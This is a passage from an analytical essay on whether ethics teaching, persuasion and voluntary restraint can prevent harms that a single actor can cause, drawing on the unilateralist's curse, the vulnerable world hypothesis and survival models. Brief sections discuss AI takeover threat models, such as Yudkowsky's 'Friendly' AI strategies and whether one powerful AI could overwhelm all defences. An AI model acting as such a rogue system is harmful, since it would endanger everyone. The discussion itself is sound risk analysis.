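In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Nearly all came from programmes that required some ethics teaching. They ranked pay first among the considerations listed and ethical concerns last. When respondents had applied to a company linked to something that troubled them, the survey gave them examples and asked whether these changed their minds. Only 55 per cent said they were now less likely to apply. The others often cited money or prestige, or said it was impossible to find a large company without ethical problems. Many also made the *replaceability argument*, that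 someone else would take the job if they refused it.

The survey had no comparison group of students who had not been taught ethics, so it cannot rule out that the respondents would have cared even less without the teaching. The sample was small and self-selected, and several respondents were desperate for work. The survey is still useful because it shows how such people behave at what is often the first point in their careers when acting ethically requires a sacrifice. A graduate who takes a job for the salary is an ordinary example of the competitive pressure that companies also face.

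*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues, 2025) compared people who had taken an ethics course with people who had not, in a sample of 464 computing students and professionals. Those who had taken one felt more capable of dealing with ethical issues (a standardised coefficient of 0.30, where 0 would mean no relationship). They were also somewhat more inclined to believe that technology can solve any problem given enough resources (0.17). The study did not assign anyone to a course, so teaching may not have caused either difference. If it did cause the second, it could work against restraint, because a person who thinks every danger has a technical fix has one less reason to hold back.

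Newer teaching methods have not yet settled whether ethics teaching changes conduct. Many universities now place ethics lessons inside technical courses, hoping that graduates will reason ethically about what they build. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) supports the practice but acknowledges that nobody has tested whether it has this effect in courses on the theory of computing. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes group discussions between students and AI agents that take different ethical positions. It reports benefits over lectures but concedes that novelty might explain them and that short-term gains from ethics training do not necessarily last. The usual format of ethics training may be part of the problem. According to *Canary in the Mine* (2025), which surveys disciplinary complaints against engineers in Quebec, most of the promising interventions consist of a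 single kind of face-to-face session, and fewer address the culture of the institutions where people work.

### Who stays away, and who stays at the extreme

Even a much better course would have to reach the right people. In the first meat experiment, 54 per cent of the students who watched the whole optional video called factory-farmed meat unethical, compared with 38 per cent of those who skipped it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues could not tell whether the video had persuaded the viewers or whether students who already disapproved were more likely to watch it. All voluntary teaching has this problem. A biologist who signs up for a seminar on catastrophic risk is probably already worried about it, and someone like Kaczynski would not sign up.

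A compulsory ethics course gets people to attend, but it cannot make them care about ethics. A university can require the course only of its own students, and a professional society only of its members. The builders of most concern may have studied in another country or taught themselves.

Even a course that reached everyone would mainly move the average. Suppose 10,000 people could make a certain pathogen, and their willingness to endanger others follows a bell curve. If everyone more than three standard deviations above the average (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how much people differ) would make it, that is 13 or 14 people. If a course then lowered everyone's willingness by 0.35 standard deviations, which is how far the two groups in the first meat experiment differed in their opinion of factory-farmed meat, about four people would still make the pathogen.

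By ordinary standards the course is a great success, because it has reduced the number of builders by 70 per cent. Shifting a group's average reduces the number of people at the extreme by a much larger proportion than the number near the middle, which critics of ethics teaching tend to overlook. But when one builder is enough to cause the harm, any of the remaining four could still cause all of it.

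The example also assumes, optimistically, that everyone moves by the same amount. If the people at the extreme ignore the course, all 13 or 14 builders remain. Teaching may also push some people the wrong way. Students who had studied charity were less inclined to avoid spending on luxuries than those who had studied meat, perhaps because they resented being challenged. If the course shifts the average attitude as before but also widens the spread by 10 per cent, there are about 12 builders. If it widens the spread by 15 per cent, there are about 18, more than at the start.

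When the researchers checked the receipts of frequent buyers, they found only one student who had clearly switched to vegetarian food after the class. The rest of the fall in meat purchases came from many people buying a little less. Schwitzgebel and colleagues calculate that a 3 per cent cut in American meat-eating would spare 256 million animals a year. Small reductions therefore help animals a great deal, but similar moderation among people who make pathogens would achieve far less.

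### Moral enhancement by medicine

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in a 2008 article that ethical teaching needs biological help. They made the argument at greater length in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012).

1. It is easier to destroy than to create, and easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same degree.
2. Technology is putting very great destruction within reach of small groups and perhaps of individuals.
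3. Human moral feelings evolved for life in small communities, so people care most about those close to them and about the near future.
4. Traditional moral education improves these feelings too slowly and too unevenly to keep up with the growth of destructive power.
5. So scientists should look for biomedical means of moral improvement, to use alongside education.

Their example for the first premise is a driver. Most people with a car could kill several pedestrians on any day, but they rarely get the chance to save as many lives. A living body needs many things to go right, and an attacker has to disrupt only one. The premise is plausible as a general tendency, but there are exceptions, such as a vaccine, which can save far more people than its inventor could have killed by hand.

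The fourth premise is harder to assess. Persson and Savulescu argued that technology has advanced much more than people's behaviour has improved since the time of Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates. They acknowledged some moral progress, such as the wider acceptance of racial equality. The experiments on teaching support the claim that its effects are uneven fairly well. In the first meat study, agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27 to 59 per cent depending on which teaching assistant had led the discussion. The experiments provide little evidence that moral improvement is too slow, because an hour in a classroom is a poor guide to what a good upbringing or a century of campaigning can do.

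They most wanted to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice. They pointed to early evidence that the hormone oxytocin can make people more trusting, and that some common antidepressants can make people more cooperative in laboratory games. They presented this as a reason for research and did not claim that a treatment was ready. Oxytocin also seems to make people favour their own group, which would be a serious defect in a drug meant to prevent wars.

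John Harris, a British bioethicist who generally favours human enhancement, objected that such treatment would threaten freedom. Quoting Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings able to stand "though free to fall", he argued that there would be no virtue in doing right if a drug made wrongdoing impossible. Persson and Savulescu replied that a stronger sense of sympathy does not make anyone unfree, since kind people can still choose cruelty but usually see good reasons not to. This reply works for a mild treatment but less well for one strong enough to be relied on, because some people will do wrong if the treatment leaves them free to. One could reasonably answer that the freedom to kill millions is not worth keeping, but that argument supports prevention in general and applies equally to locking up the virus.

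Harris also held that morality depends on working out what is right, so education and clearer thinking would do more good than stronger feelings. This applies to mistaken actors, such as a virologist who wrongly believes that a dangerous experiment will save lives. The virologist does not lack altruism, and more of it might make them more determined to go ahead.

The most damaging objection is that the people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to want it. Ethics courses have the same problem. Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that a safe and effective moral enhancement should be obligatory for this reason, but compelling the unwilling is a version of the enforcement argument, using a drug instead of inspections. A government would have to treat nearly everyone or identify the dangerous few, and if it could identify them, it might more simply keep them away from the pathogens.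 It would also need other governments to do the same. The officials in charge would be as morally limited as everybody else, as Persson and Savulescu acknowledged.

### Objectors and the law

Ethical teaching can help restrain reckless builders by reaching the people who work for them, even if it doesn't change the builders' own minds. Suppose that a secret project employs 200 people and that good teaching has made one engineer in 50 willing to report it. If each decides independently, the chance that at least one will report it is about 98 per cent. One informant may be enough to stop the project, just as one builder may be enough to cause harm. In a team of five the chance drops to about 10 per cent, and someone working alone has no colleagues to object. Project leaders can also avoid hiring people who look likely to talk.

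The evidence that ethical teaching makes people more likely to act on ethical problems is thin but mildly encouraging. Padiyath and colleagues asked 132 people who had met an ethical problem at work whether they had acted on it, for example by raising it with managers, refusing the work or telling someone outside. Those who felt more capable of dealing with ethical issues were more likely to have acted, as were those who thought workplaces respond to such concerns. People who had taken an ethics course scored higher on both measures. However, acting on a problem may have made people more confident, rather than confidence leading them to act.

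McNamara and colleagues recount that software engineers at Volkswagen objected to managers about the device that cheated the emissions tests, but did not go to the authorities. The company sold the cars anyway, and the fraud came to light after outside researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. The excess pollution led to an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States alone, and by 2017 the affair had cost Volkswagen about $30 billion. The engineers recognised the wrong and had the courage to object, but they told only the people with the most to gain from ignoring them. An ethics course that covers regulators' reporting channels and the legal protection for those who use them might therefore be more useful than another lesson on recognising a dilemma.

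The Volkswagen scandal then became a kind of ethical teaching. Of the 63 students in McNamara and colleagues' experiment, 19 mentioned the news story, and none of them was willing to write test-evading software, while 12 of the other 44 were. Students who follow such news may be more conscientious to begin with, but the difference is larger than any the ACM code produced. The students had a scandal to remember because there was a law against what Volkswagen did and someone to enforce it.

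Teaching may also build support for such laws. In the survey by Abdalla and colleagues, 30 per cent of final-year students and recent graduates were concerned about military use of their work, but they guessed that only 17 per cent of their field felt the same. People who think they are alone are unlikely to organise or press for legislation, and a classroom discussion can easily show them that others share their concern. Some respondents who applied to the companies anyway put the responsibility on managers or lawmakers, and one hoped that legislation would deal with the problem. That hope is a weak reason for taking the job, but a legislator drafting the bill could count on that person's support.

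## Why the least careful actor can decide the outcome

The argument depends heavily on Step 1, the claim that some technologies can do single-builder harm, which one actor can cause alone. If all harm were cumulative, like the soot from 100 identical factories, persuading 95 of the owners to shut their furnaces would remove 95 per cent of the harm, and it would matter much less that ethics courses fail to reach the last few.

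Restraint by most laboratories might not reduce the harm from a self-copying organism at all. If 100 laboratories could each make one and 95 dropped the project, a single escape from one of the other five would still cause the full damage.

### Restraint as a weakest-link good

Economists call something a public good if everybody benefits from it whether or not they helped to provide it. They had traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of everyone's contributions. Jack Hirshleifer described two other possibilities in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Under the *weakest-link* rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, and under the *best-shot* rule, everyone gets as much as the largest provides.

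His weakest-link case was a low-lying island where each resident maintains the dyke along one stretch of coast. If xᵢ is the height of resident i's dyke, the island's protection X is

X = min xᵢ

as Hirshleifer wrote in a correction of 1985. If four residents build to three metres and a fifth builds to one, a two-metre flood gets in. Each resident has, in effect, a veto over the total.

Safety from a technology that one actor can build alone follows the same weakest-link rule as flood protection from dykes, because it depends on the least restrained actor. If one of a hundred laboratories is sure to release the organism, the caution of the other ninety-nine adds no safety. Building the technology follows the best-shot rule, because whoever goes furthest decides what the world gets. This helps in the case of a vaccine, since only one team has to succeed.

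Voluntary restraint is more likely under the weakest-link rule than it first appears. An islander who saves money on his dyke floods his own house, so once his neighbours have built to three metres, he has a selfish reason to match them. He has much less reason when contributions add up, because his own share hardly changes the total. Some economists therefore think people are more likely to provide a weakest-link good voluntarily than one where contributions add up. The same reasoning offers some hope that states will hold back on condition that the others do, provided each state would be among the victims and knows it.

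The dyke analogy assumes that everyone wants to prevent a disaster, but a malicious developer wants to cause one. A competitor may accept a small chance of disaster because it keeps the profit from the technology while everyone shares the harm. A mistaken developer believes that the existing precautions are already enough.

Many real cases are also less extreme than the island. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, studied "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still help, and "better-shot" goods, for which the largest matters most. They considered both prevalent in collective action between countries, and their examples included dyke building and atmospheric monitoring. When safety is a weaker-link good, each additional cautious actor reduces the danger somewhat, even if a careless one remains.

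### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, wrote the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In it, he sorted strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate.

A *local* strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to complete one task. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a country's voters or the member states of the United Nations, to act in a certain way. A *unanimous* strategy needs everyone to do so, which means one defector or a small group can make it fail.

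Yudkowsky thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because raising $100 million is hard but far easier than changing world politics. Majoritarian strategies sometimes work for people prepared to spend decades building a movement, although he warned that history books mostly leave out the movements that failed. He considered unanimous strategies unworkable and complained that people propose them anyway.

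This gives a ranking of technology strategies by how much cooperation they need. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, since one well-funded team can do it. Slowing down a dangerous one is a majoritarian strategy and difficult, but each funder or researcher who withdraws slows the work even if others carry on. Halting a technology altogether tends to require unanimity, because it will still arrive, perhaps later, if anyone continues. He therefore put relinquishment among the impossible strategies.

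Yudkowsky thought that a majoritarian AI policy, which needs most actors to comply but not all, could work under two conditions. The first powerful AI must be unable to cause a global catastrophe by itself, and a majority of "Friendly" AIs (those that do not want to harm people) must be able to protect everyone from a harmful minority. The world would then resemble the one before nuclear and biological weapons, when defectors could do damage but not on a global scale. Laws that made researchers disclose their safety methods might then be good enough, even though some mistakes would get through. Unanimity would be necessary only if one AI could destroy humanity despite the efforts of the Friendly ones, and no AI was strong enough to stop people from building more. Yudkowsky compared that situation to dealing cards from a pack, where the ace of clubs must eventually turn up. He thought it unlikely,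 and was glad, since he could see no way out of it. He proposed a local plan, in which somebody would make sure that the first AI to cross the critical threshold was Friendly.

His ranking treats agreeing to a ban and complying with one as the same thing. Relinquishing a technology requires every capable actor to comply, but they need not all agree, because a majority with inspectors and police may be able to make the rest comply. The ranking is therefore a good argument against relying on voluntary relinquishment, but a weaker one against enforced relinquishment.

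Unanimity is also harder to reach when more actors are capable of building the technology. Five governments might all agree to something that five million programmers never would. In his chapter, Yudkowsky suggested that many actors could build AI. He contrasted it with nuclear weapons, where controls focus on plutonium and enriched uranium, and pointed out that computers were already in wristwatches and dishwashers. He wrote this before the leading AI systems came to depend on enormous data centres, so he may have overestimated the number of actors, at least for now.

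### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that even a group made up entirely of well-meaning people will go ahead with harmful projects too often if any one of them can act alone.

The idea is adapted from auctions. Bidders for an item of uncertain value each estimate what it is worth, and the one with the highest estimate usually wins. If the average estimate is about right, the highest is too high, so the winner has probably overpaid. This "winner's curse" gets worse as the number of bidders grows.

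In one hypothetical example, any of the world's 20 most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it. The remaining nation estimates that the benefits outweigh the downsides and goes ahead, lowering the temperature by almost one degree for everybody. The outcome depends on the most favourable opinion rather than the average one.

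The mathematics is short. Let V* be the true value of a project to everyone, which is negative if the project does more harm than good. Nobody knows V*. Each of N actors forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the chance that an error is no larger than x. When V* is negative, the chance that a particular actor wrongly goes ahead is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

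If the errors are independent, the chance that all N actors avoid the mistake is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor then goes ahead only if the error is greater than 1, which gives p = 0.159. A single actor would make the mistake about one time in six. With four actors, the chance that someone makes it is 50 per cent, with five it is 58 per cent, and with 20, as in the cooling example, it is 97 per cent. Everyone in the model cares only about the common good and their estimates are right on average, so the excess action comes entirely from letting the most optimistic actor decide.

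Bostrom and colleagues cite a real case from Australia, which had almost no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that "a few rabbits could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Their other historical case is harder to judge. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept the secret. The staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy fuelled the Cold War and kept policy in the hands of a small elite. They knew that publication might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa, but decided that the benefits were greater. Bostrom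 and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to know whether the staff were wrong. Either way, the four governments' secrecy lasted only until someone else worked out the mechanism and chose to publish it.

The model's percentages hold only if the actors' errors are independent. If five governments all relied on the same adviser, they would make the same errors, and the chance of a wrong decision would be 16 per cent, the same as for one government. Scientists who read the same journals and attend the same conferences probably make partly correlated errors, so the formula may overstate how often the curse affects them.

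### A higher threshold for well-meaning actors

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues proposed the principle of conformity, under which people acting for the common good should become less willing to go ahead when any one of them could do so alone. Their willingness should fall by enough that the group no longer acts too often. Bostrom and colleagues described several ways to do this.

The simplest remedy is for the actors to share what they know before anyone decides. This can fail because people with the same facts still disagree. Sharing may also be the dangerous act itself, for example, if scientists have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV and are deciding whether to tell anyone.

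Actors can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone. A careful bidder at an auction asks what the item is likely to be worth if their bid is the highest, and bids less as a result. Similarly, a government that wants to cool the planet can ask what it would conclude if every other capable government had looked at similar evidence and declined. The most likely explanation would be that its own estimate was too high. In a version of the model where the values of possible projects also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, two actors do best if each acts only on an estimate above 0.54, and four do best with a threshold of 1.

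If all five actors in the earlier example adopt a threshold of 1, each goes ahead only when its error is greater than 2. The chance that someone builds falls from 58 per cent to about 11 per cent. The extra caution rarely stops a clearly good project, because only one actor has to go ahead. If the project's true value is +1, at least one of the five will still do so 97 per cent of the time.

Finally, actors can keep their own opinions but let somebody else decide, a policy that Bostrom and colleagues summed up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest actor decide, brings the chance of a mistake back to 16 per cent. A majority vote does much better, because the result depends on the middle estimate rather than the extremes. Existing institutions can also make these decisions. After two studies that some people thought might help makers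 of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers and seek outside advice on the worrying ones.

The table shows how the five actors fare under different rules when the true value is −1.

| What the five actors do | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Each acts on any estimate above 0 | 58% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1 | 11% |
| Four use the threshold of 1, and one acts on any estimate above 0 | 23% |
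| All five obey a majority vote | 3% |
| Four refuse outright, and one builds regardless | 100% |

One well-meaning actor who ignores the threshold roughly doubles the risk, from 11 to 23 per cent. That is a serious loss, but the restraint of the other four still reduces the risk a great deal. If one actor will build regardless, their restraint prevents nothing. Humility can correct an error of judgement, but an indifferent actor may correctly judge that the project would harm everyone else and build it anyway.

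Actors who share the same aim do not need enforcement to follow the remedy. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2012) proved that the best strategies for a group of identical actors are also Nash equilibria, meaning that none of them could do better by changing strategy alone. A well-meaning actor who understands the curse therefore wants to keep to the higher threshold. The proof assumes identical actors, so it does not cover a group in which some gain personally from building and others do not.

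Bostrom and colleagues came close to this problem in another version of the cooling example. Four nations agree to vote and obey the result. A fifth wants to vote too but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They asked whether the other four should exclude it, since it would influence their decision without giving up any freedom. That is a fair question about voting, but excluding the fifth nation would not stop it from cooling the planet. The principle of conformity applies only to people acting from concern for the common good, and Bostrom and colleagues did not offer it as a defence against anyone else.

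Obeying national law has a related weakness, which they did point out. If scientists everywhere defer to their own governments, whichever government views a project most favorably decides whether it goes ahead. The laboratory that moved its bird flu experiment abroad found such a government.

The unilateralist's curse can also work against restraint. When a plan needs everyone's participation, one well-meaning party that is too pessimistic about it can block it. Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. A treaty to relinquish a technology could therefore fail because a single conscientious government overestimated the ban's drawbacks.

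### How much persuasion can still achieve

The same formula shows that persuading most actors can greatly reduce the risk, even if a few remain unpersuaded. If each of 100 actors has an independent 10 per cent chance of building something that would do all its harm at once, the chance that nobody builds it is 0.9 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about one in 38,000. If campaigners completely persuade 95 of them not to build it, leaving five who might, the chance that nobody does rises to 59 per cent. The risk therefore falls from near certainty to 41 per cent.

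However, most of the reduction in risk comes from the last few agreements. When campaigners have persuaded 50 of the 100, the risk is still 99.5 per cent. It falls to 65 per cent at 90 and 10 per cent at 99. The first 50 agreements achieve almost nothing by themselves, whereas with soot, each owner who agrees to stop removes as much pollution as the one before. Campaigners who stop halfway because they see no results may be making a mistake.

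The 41 per cent figure also holds only if the five who remain are no more dangerous than the others were. In practice, they are likely to be the people least persuaded by argument. If each of them has a 50 per cent chance of building the technology, the chance that at least one does is 97 per cent.

Persuasion does far better when each builder is unlikely to cause the harm. Suppose that 100 laboratories work with a dangerous virus, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an escape that starts a pandemic. The combined risk is 9.5 per cent a year. If 95 of them close, it falls to 0.5 per cent, so closing 95 per cent of the laboratories removes about 95 per cent of the risk. The reduction is proportional, as it is for soot, although a single escape would still do all the damage. This is because the combined risk from N laboratories, each with probability p of causing a pandemic,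 is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is very close to N × p when the probabilities are small, so each laboratory adds about the same amount.

The least careful actor decides the outcome when that actor is likely to cause the whole harm, or when so many actors could cause it that one of them probably will. The mere fact that one actor could cause it is not enough. For example, closing most of the world's risky laboratories is a good defence against the accidental release of a virus, even if a few stay open, but it offers little protection against a group that intends to release one.

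### Institutions that already manage the problem

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Armstrong accepted the mathematics but doubted that it describes much of ordinary life. He thought that most cities could probably afford to cool the planet, but that one was very unlikely to do so if the rest of the world objected. Governments handle such matters through long, tedious negotiations in which they share information and compare estimates. This is roughly what the principle of conformity recommends, though governments did not need to learn the principle to do it.

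He added that society often gains when individuals ignore the curse. A researcher who uses a computer to search for malaria drugs may find a promising molecule that shows signs of side effects, and rivals may have already passed over it. The researcher should almost certainly send it on, because the later stages of drug development exist to find such dangers. An entrepreneur whose idea everyone else thinks worthless is probably wrong, but the economy benefits when such people try.

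These are good examples, but each includes a safeguard against the optimist causing harm, whether clinical trials or a shortage of customers. Armstrong himself named three areas where such safeguards may be missing. The first is tail risks, meaning small chances of extreme harm, which society prepares for badly. When critics challenged scientists who were making flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them, the scientists tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, methods that suit ordinary laboratory risks. The second is under-regulated fields, such as the oil industry when it began putting lead in petrol in the 1920s. The third is new technologies, which governments seldom regulate in advance. He thought future AI belonged in all three areas.

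His account of negotiation also offers less support for relying on persuasion than it may seem to. He describes talks that continue until all the powerful parties accept the result, at least grudgingly, and the less powerful objectors are few and overruled. Overruling a city that wants to cool the planet would take more than reasoning with it.

### Mavericks

A different objection is that people who act without permission do a lot of good. In *Against Multilateralism*, the blogger srconstantin (2019) gave the example of the freedom to roam in many Scandinavian countries, where anyone may walk across other people's land in the countryside without asking. If walkers needed every landowner's consent, people would take few long walks.

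Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history does not clearly support their principle. Applied to the past, it could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, which they admitted was embarrassing. It would also have required Daniel Ellsberg not to leak the Pentagon Papers, a secret American government history of the Vietnam War, since most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably opposed a leak.

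"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests several explanations for why acting against the consensus seems to have worked well in the past. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed. Scholars may have deferred too much to authority, in which case the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Or humanity may have been lucky. Separate bets would be unlikely to keep succeeding by chance, but centuries of scientific boldness may have been one large bet on the benefits of science. Whether Daniel Ellsberg defied the majority by leaking the Pentagon Papers also depends on whose opinions count, because the American public might have voted for the leak.

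It is also doubtful that Galileo's judges or Ellsberg's colleagues were honestly estimating the common good, as the model assumes everyone does. When most members of a group are protecting their own positions, their disagreement with a maverick is poor evidence that the maverick is wrong.

The objection should make people reluctant to apply the principle of conformity widely. As Bostrom and colleagues recognised, discouraging independent action could leave a society worse off if excessive deference is still common. But the freedom to roam requires walkers not to disturb the natural environment, and a walker who breaks that condition damages only a field or two. If Galileo had been wrong, the harm would have been limited to some mistaken books. Past successes are much less reassuring when a single failure could be final, so the case for tolerating mavericks in astronomy does little to justify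 tolerating them in work with pathogens.

### How many technologies fit

Few technologies do all their harm through a single builder, and most of those in this debate do only part of it that way. Each country that acquires nuclear weapons makes nuclear war more likely, but not certain. Whether one builder can cause all the harm also depends on which harm one has in mind. A clinic that edits embryos badly can injure the children it creates and perhaps their descendants, but a large change in the human population would take many clinics over many years. He Jiankui caused all of the harm if it consists in crossing a moral line by creating the first edited baby.

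Solar geoengineering is a weaker example of this problem than its frequent use suggests. One state could cool the whole planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, but the particles fall out within a couple of years. The state would have to keep replacing them in full view of other governments, which would have time to object, bargain or interfere. Bostrom and colleagues noted that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo an action, although undoing it wastes resources and may lead to a wasteful struggle between those who want the action and those who oppose it.

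Organisms that spread by themselves and dangerous information fit best, since nobody can reliably recall either. Austin's rabbits show that one careless person can start a lasting disaster, though farmland pests are far less serious than the end of civilisation. Step 1 is only the claim that *some* technologies are of this kind, so the objection doesn't refute it. A campaigner who cites Step 1 still has to show that the technology in question is one of them.

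Whether AI counts as a single-builder harm depends on what one dangerous system could do in a world full of other systems. Someone who expects the first very powerful AI to overwhelm every defence has good reason to treat it as one. Someone who expects many systems of similar strength to restrain a rogue one can reject step 1 for AI and still accept it for a virus.

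## What changes when the capability is widely available

Some capable actors will not accept restraint (step 3 of the argument), and diffusion makes capable actors more numerous (step 4). These claims are much more alarming together than apart, because a handful of capable actors might all turn out to be reasonable, and a fanatic who cannot build anything mainly troubles the people around him.

### Easy nukes

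Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. The balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than care.

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb from it turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. To show what a black ball might look like, Nick Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

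Szilard first tries persuasion, as he did in reality. He asks the physicists most likely to make the same discovery not to publish. Few will agree unless he explains why, but explaining spreads the secret. Anyone who teaches caution about dangerous knowledge has a version of this problem. Szilard then wins over Albert Einstein and the US government, which bans nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Universities close their physics departments, and the expelled students wonder what the secret is. Some work it out. One tells a friend the secret to show off, an opponent of the ban publishes it on principle, and scientists abroad discover it independently. After the first few cities are destroyed, the authorities confiscate glass and batteries, but people have hidden some, and extortionists, people with grudges and the curious destroy more cities.

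The story suggests how much of the world's nuclear restraint depends on uranium being hard to enrich, though it is not evidence about physics. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), gives a real example. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it. Another physicist, Peter Zimmerman, read the interview and soon worked out a design anyway. The remaining obstacle was getting plutonium, which nobody knows an easy way to make and which states control by treaty.

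### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition, which he thinks describes the present world, has three features.

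1. *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* States cannot reliably stop an individual or small group on their territory from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
2. *Limited capacity for global governance.* States have no reliable way of solving problems that require them all to cooperate, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
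3. *Diverse motivations.* Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls those few the "apocalyptic residual". A *Type-1 vulnerability* exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the actions of this group make devastation extremely likely. (In his other types, the devastation comes from a hidden hazard or from incentives that tempt ordinary actors.) The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to create this vulnerability. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort could produce a germ that kills billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

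His case for step 3 is mostly about large numbers. Human characters and circumstances vary so much that however cruel or self-defeating an act is, some fraction of people would choose it. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. At the same rate, a profession of 180,000 would have only about a 16 per cent chance of containing even one such person. So step 3 becomes much more plausible as step 4 proceeds, and a critic who finds it far-fetched may be thinking of a technology that few people have yet.

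Bostrom doubts that changing people's preferences would do much about Type-1 vulnerabilities. If one willing person is enough to cause devastation, persuasion has to leave no one willing. If it takes many, halving their number might still cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive the new technology will be. It may be about as likely to let one person kill a million people as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. That range covers about four tenfold steps, and halving the number of willing people is equivalent to 0.3 of a step, so it makes a difference in only about 7.5 per cent of the range.

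He is more hopeful about the first few years of a technology, when using it still requires special equipment and expertise. The people able to use it might then all work in one type of laboratory, so screening applicants more closely could substantially reduce the danger. Teaching should also be more effective in this period. A course for a few thousand virologists can reach nearly everyone able to use a technique, provided it comes before the technique is easy enough for people outside the field.

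Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as "an open question", but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen calls the rough opposite the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He also shows how a civilisation could be mistaken about which world it lives in. His example is a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one and would find the idea of a burning planet absurd. But burning magnesium is hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and the first chemist to combine a little oxygen with a strong spark could set the sands alight. Long survival is therefore weak evidence of safety when the danger depends on knowledge that nobody has had before.

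Bostrom's main remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities is surveillance close enough to catch people while they are still preparing, but such surveillance has serious problems of its own.

### A formula for survival

The physician John Sotos tried to quantify the danger in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018). He wanted to explain why astronomers have found no signals from other planets, and one possible explanation is that civilisations that learn to engineer living things do not last long.

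His model has two quantities. *E* is the number of entities (people, groups or states) that control a means of ending civilisation, and *P* is the probability that any one of them will set it off in a given year. *P* covers every cause, including hatred, mental illness and incompetence, so well-meaning people who misjudge a project count too. If the entities act independently and the first use is always fatal, the chance that civilisation survives to year *y* is

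C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

This is the formula for the chance that nobody builds, from the discussion of the least careful actor, with the years added. Setting C(y) to one half gives the median survival time. When *P* is small it is very nearly

median ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)

Sotos estimates that *E* is about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. Even with only two, for civilisation to have a 50 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, each leader's chance of ending it must be below 0.035 per cent per year.

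To see how far biotechnology might raise *E*, he searched PubMed, the main index of medical research, for work on genetic techniques. He found 585,004 papers from 2008 to 2015, with 1,555,661 different author names. About 180,000 of these names appeared on five or more papers. He reasoned that these might be roughly the people able to use a genetic method of ending civilisation if someone discovered one.

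Nobody knows what *P* would be for such people. Suppose it is one in ten million per year, which is very low for a figure that includes accidents. The table shows the results for several combinations.

| Capable actors (E) | Yearly probability for each (P) | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 39 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 20 million | 77 years |
| 360,000 | 1 in 20 million | 39 years |
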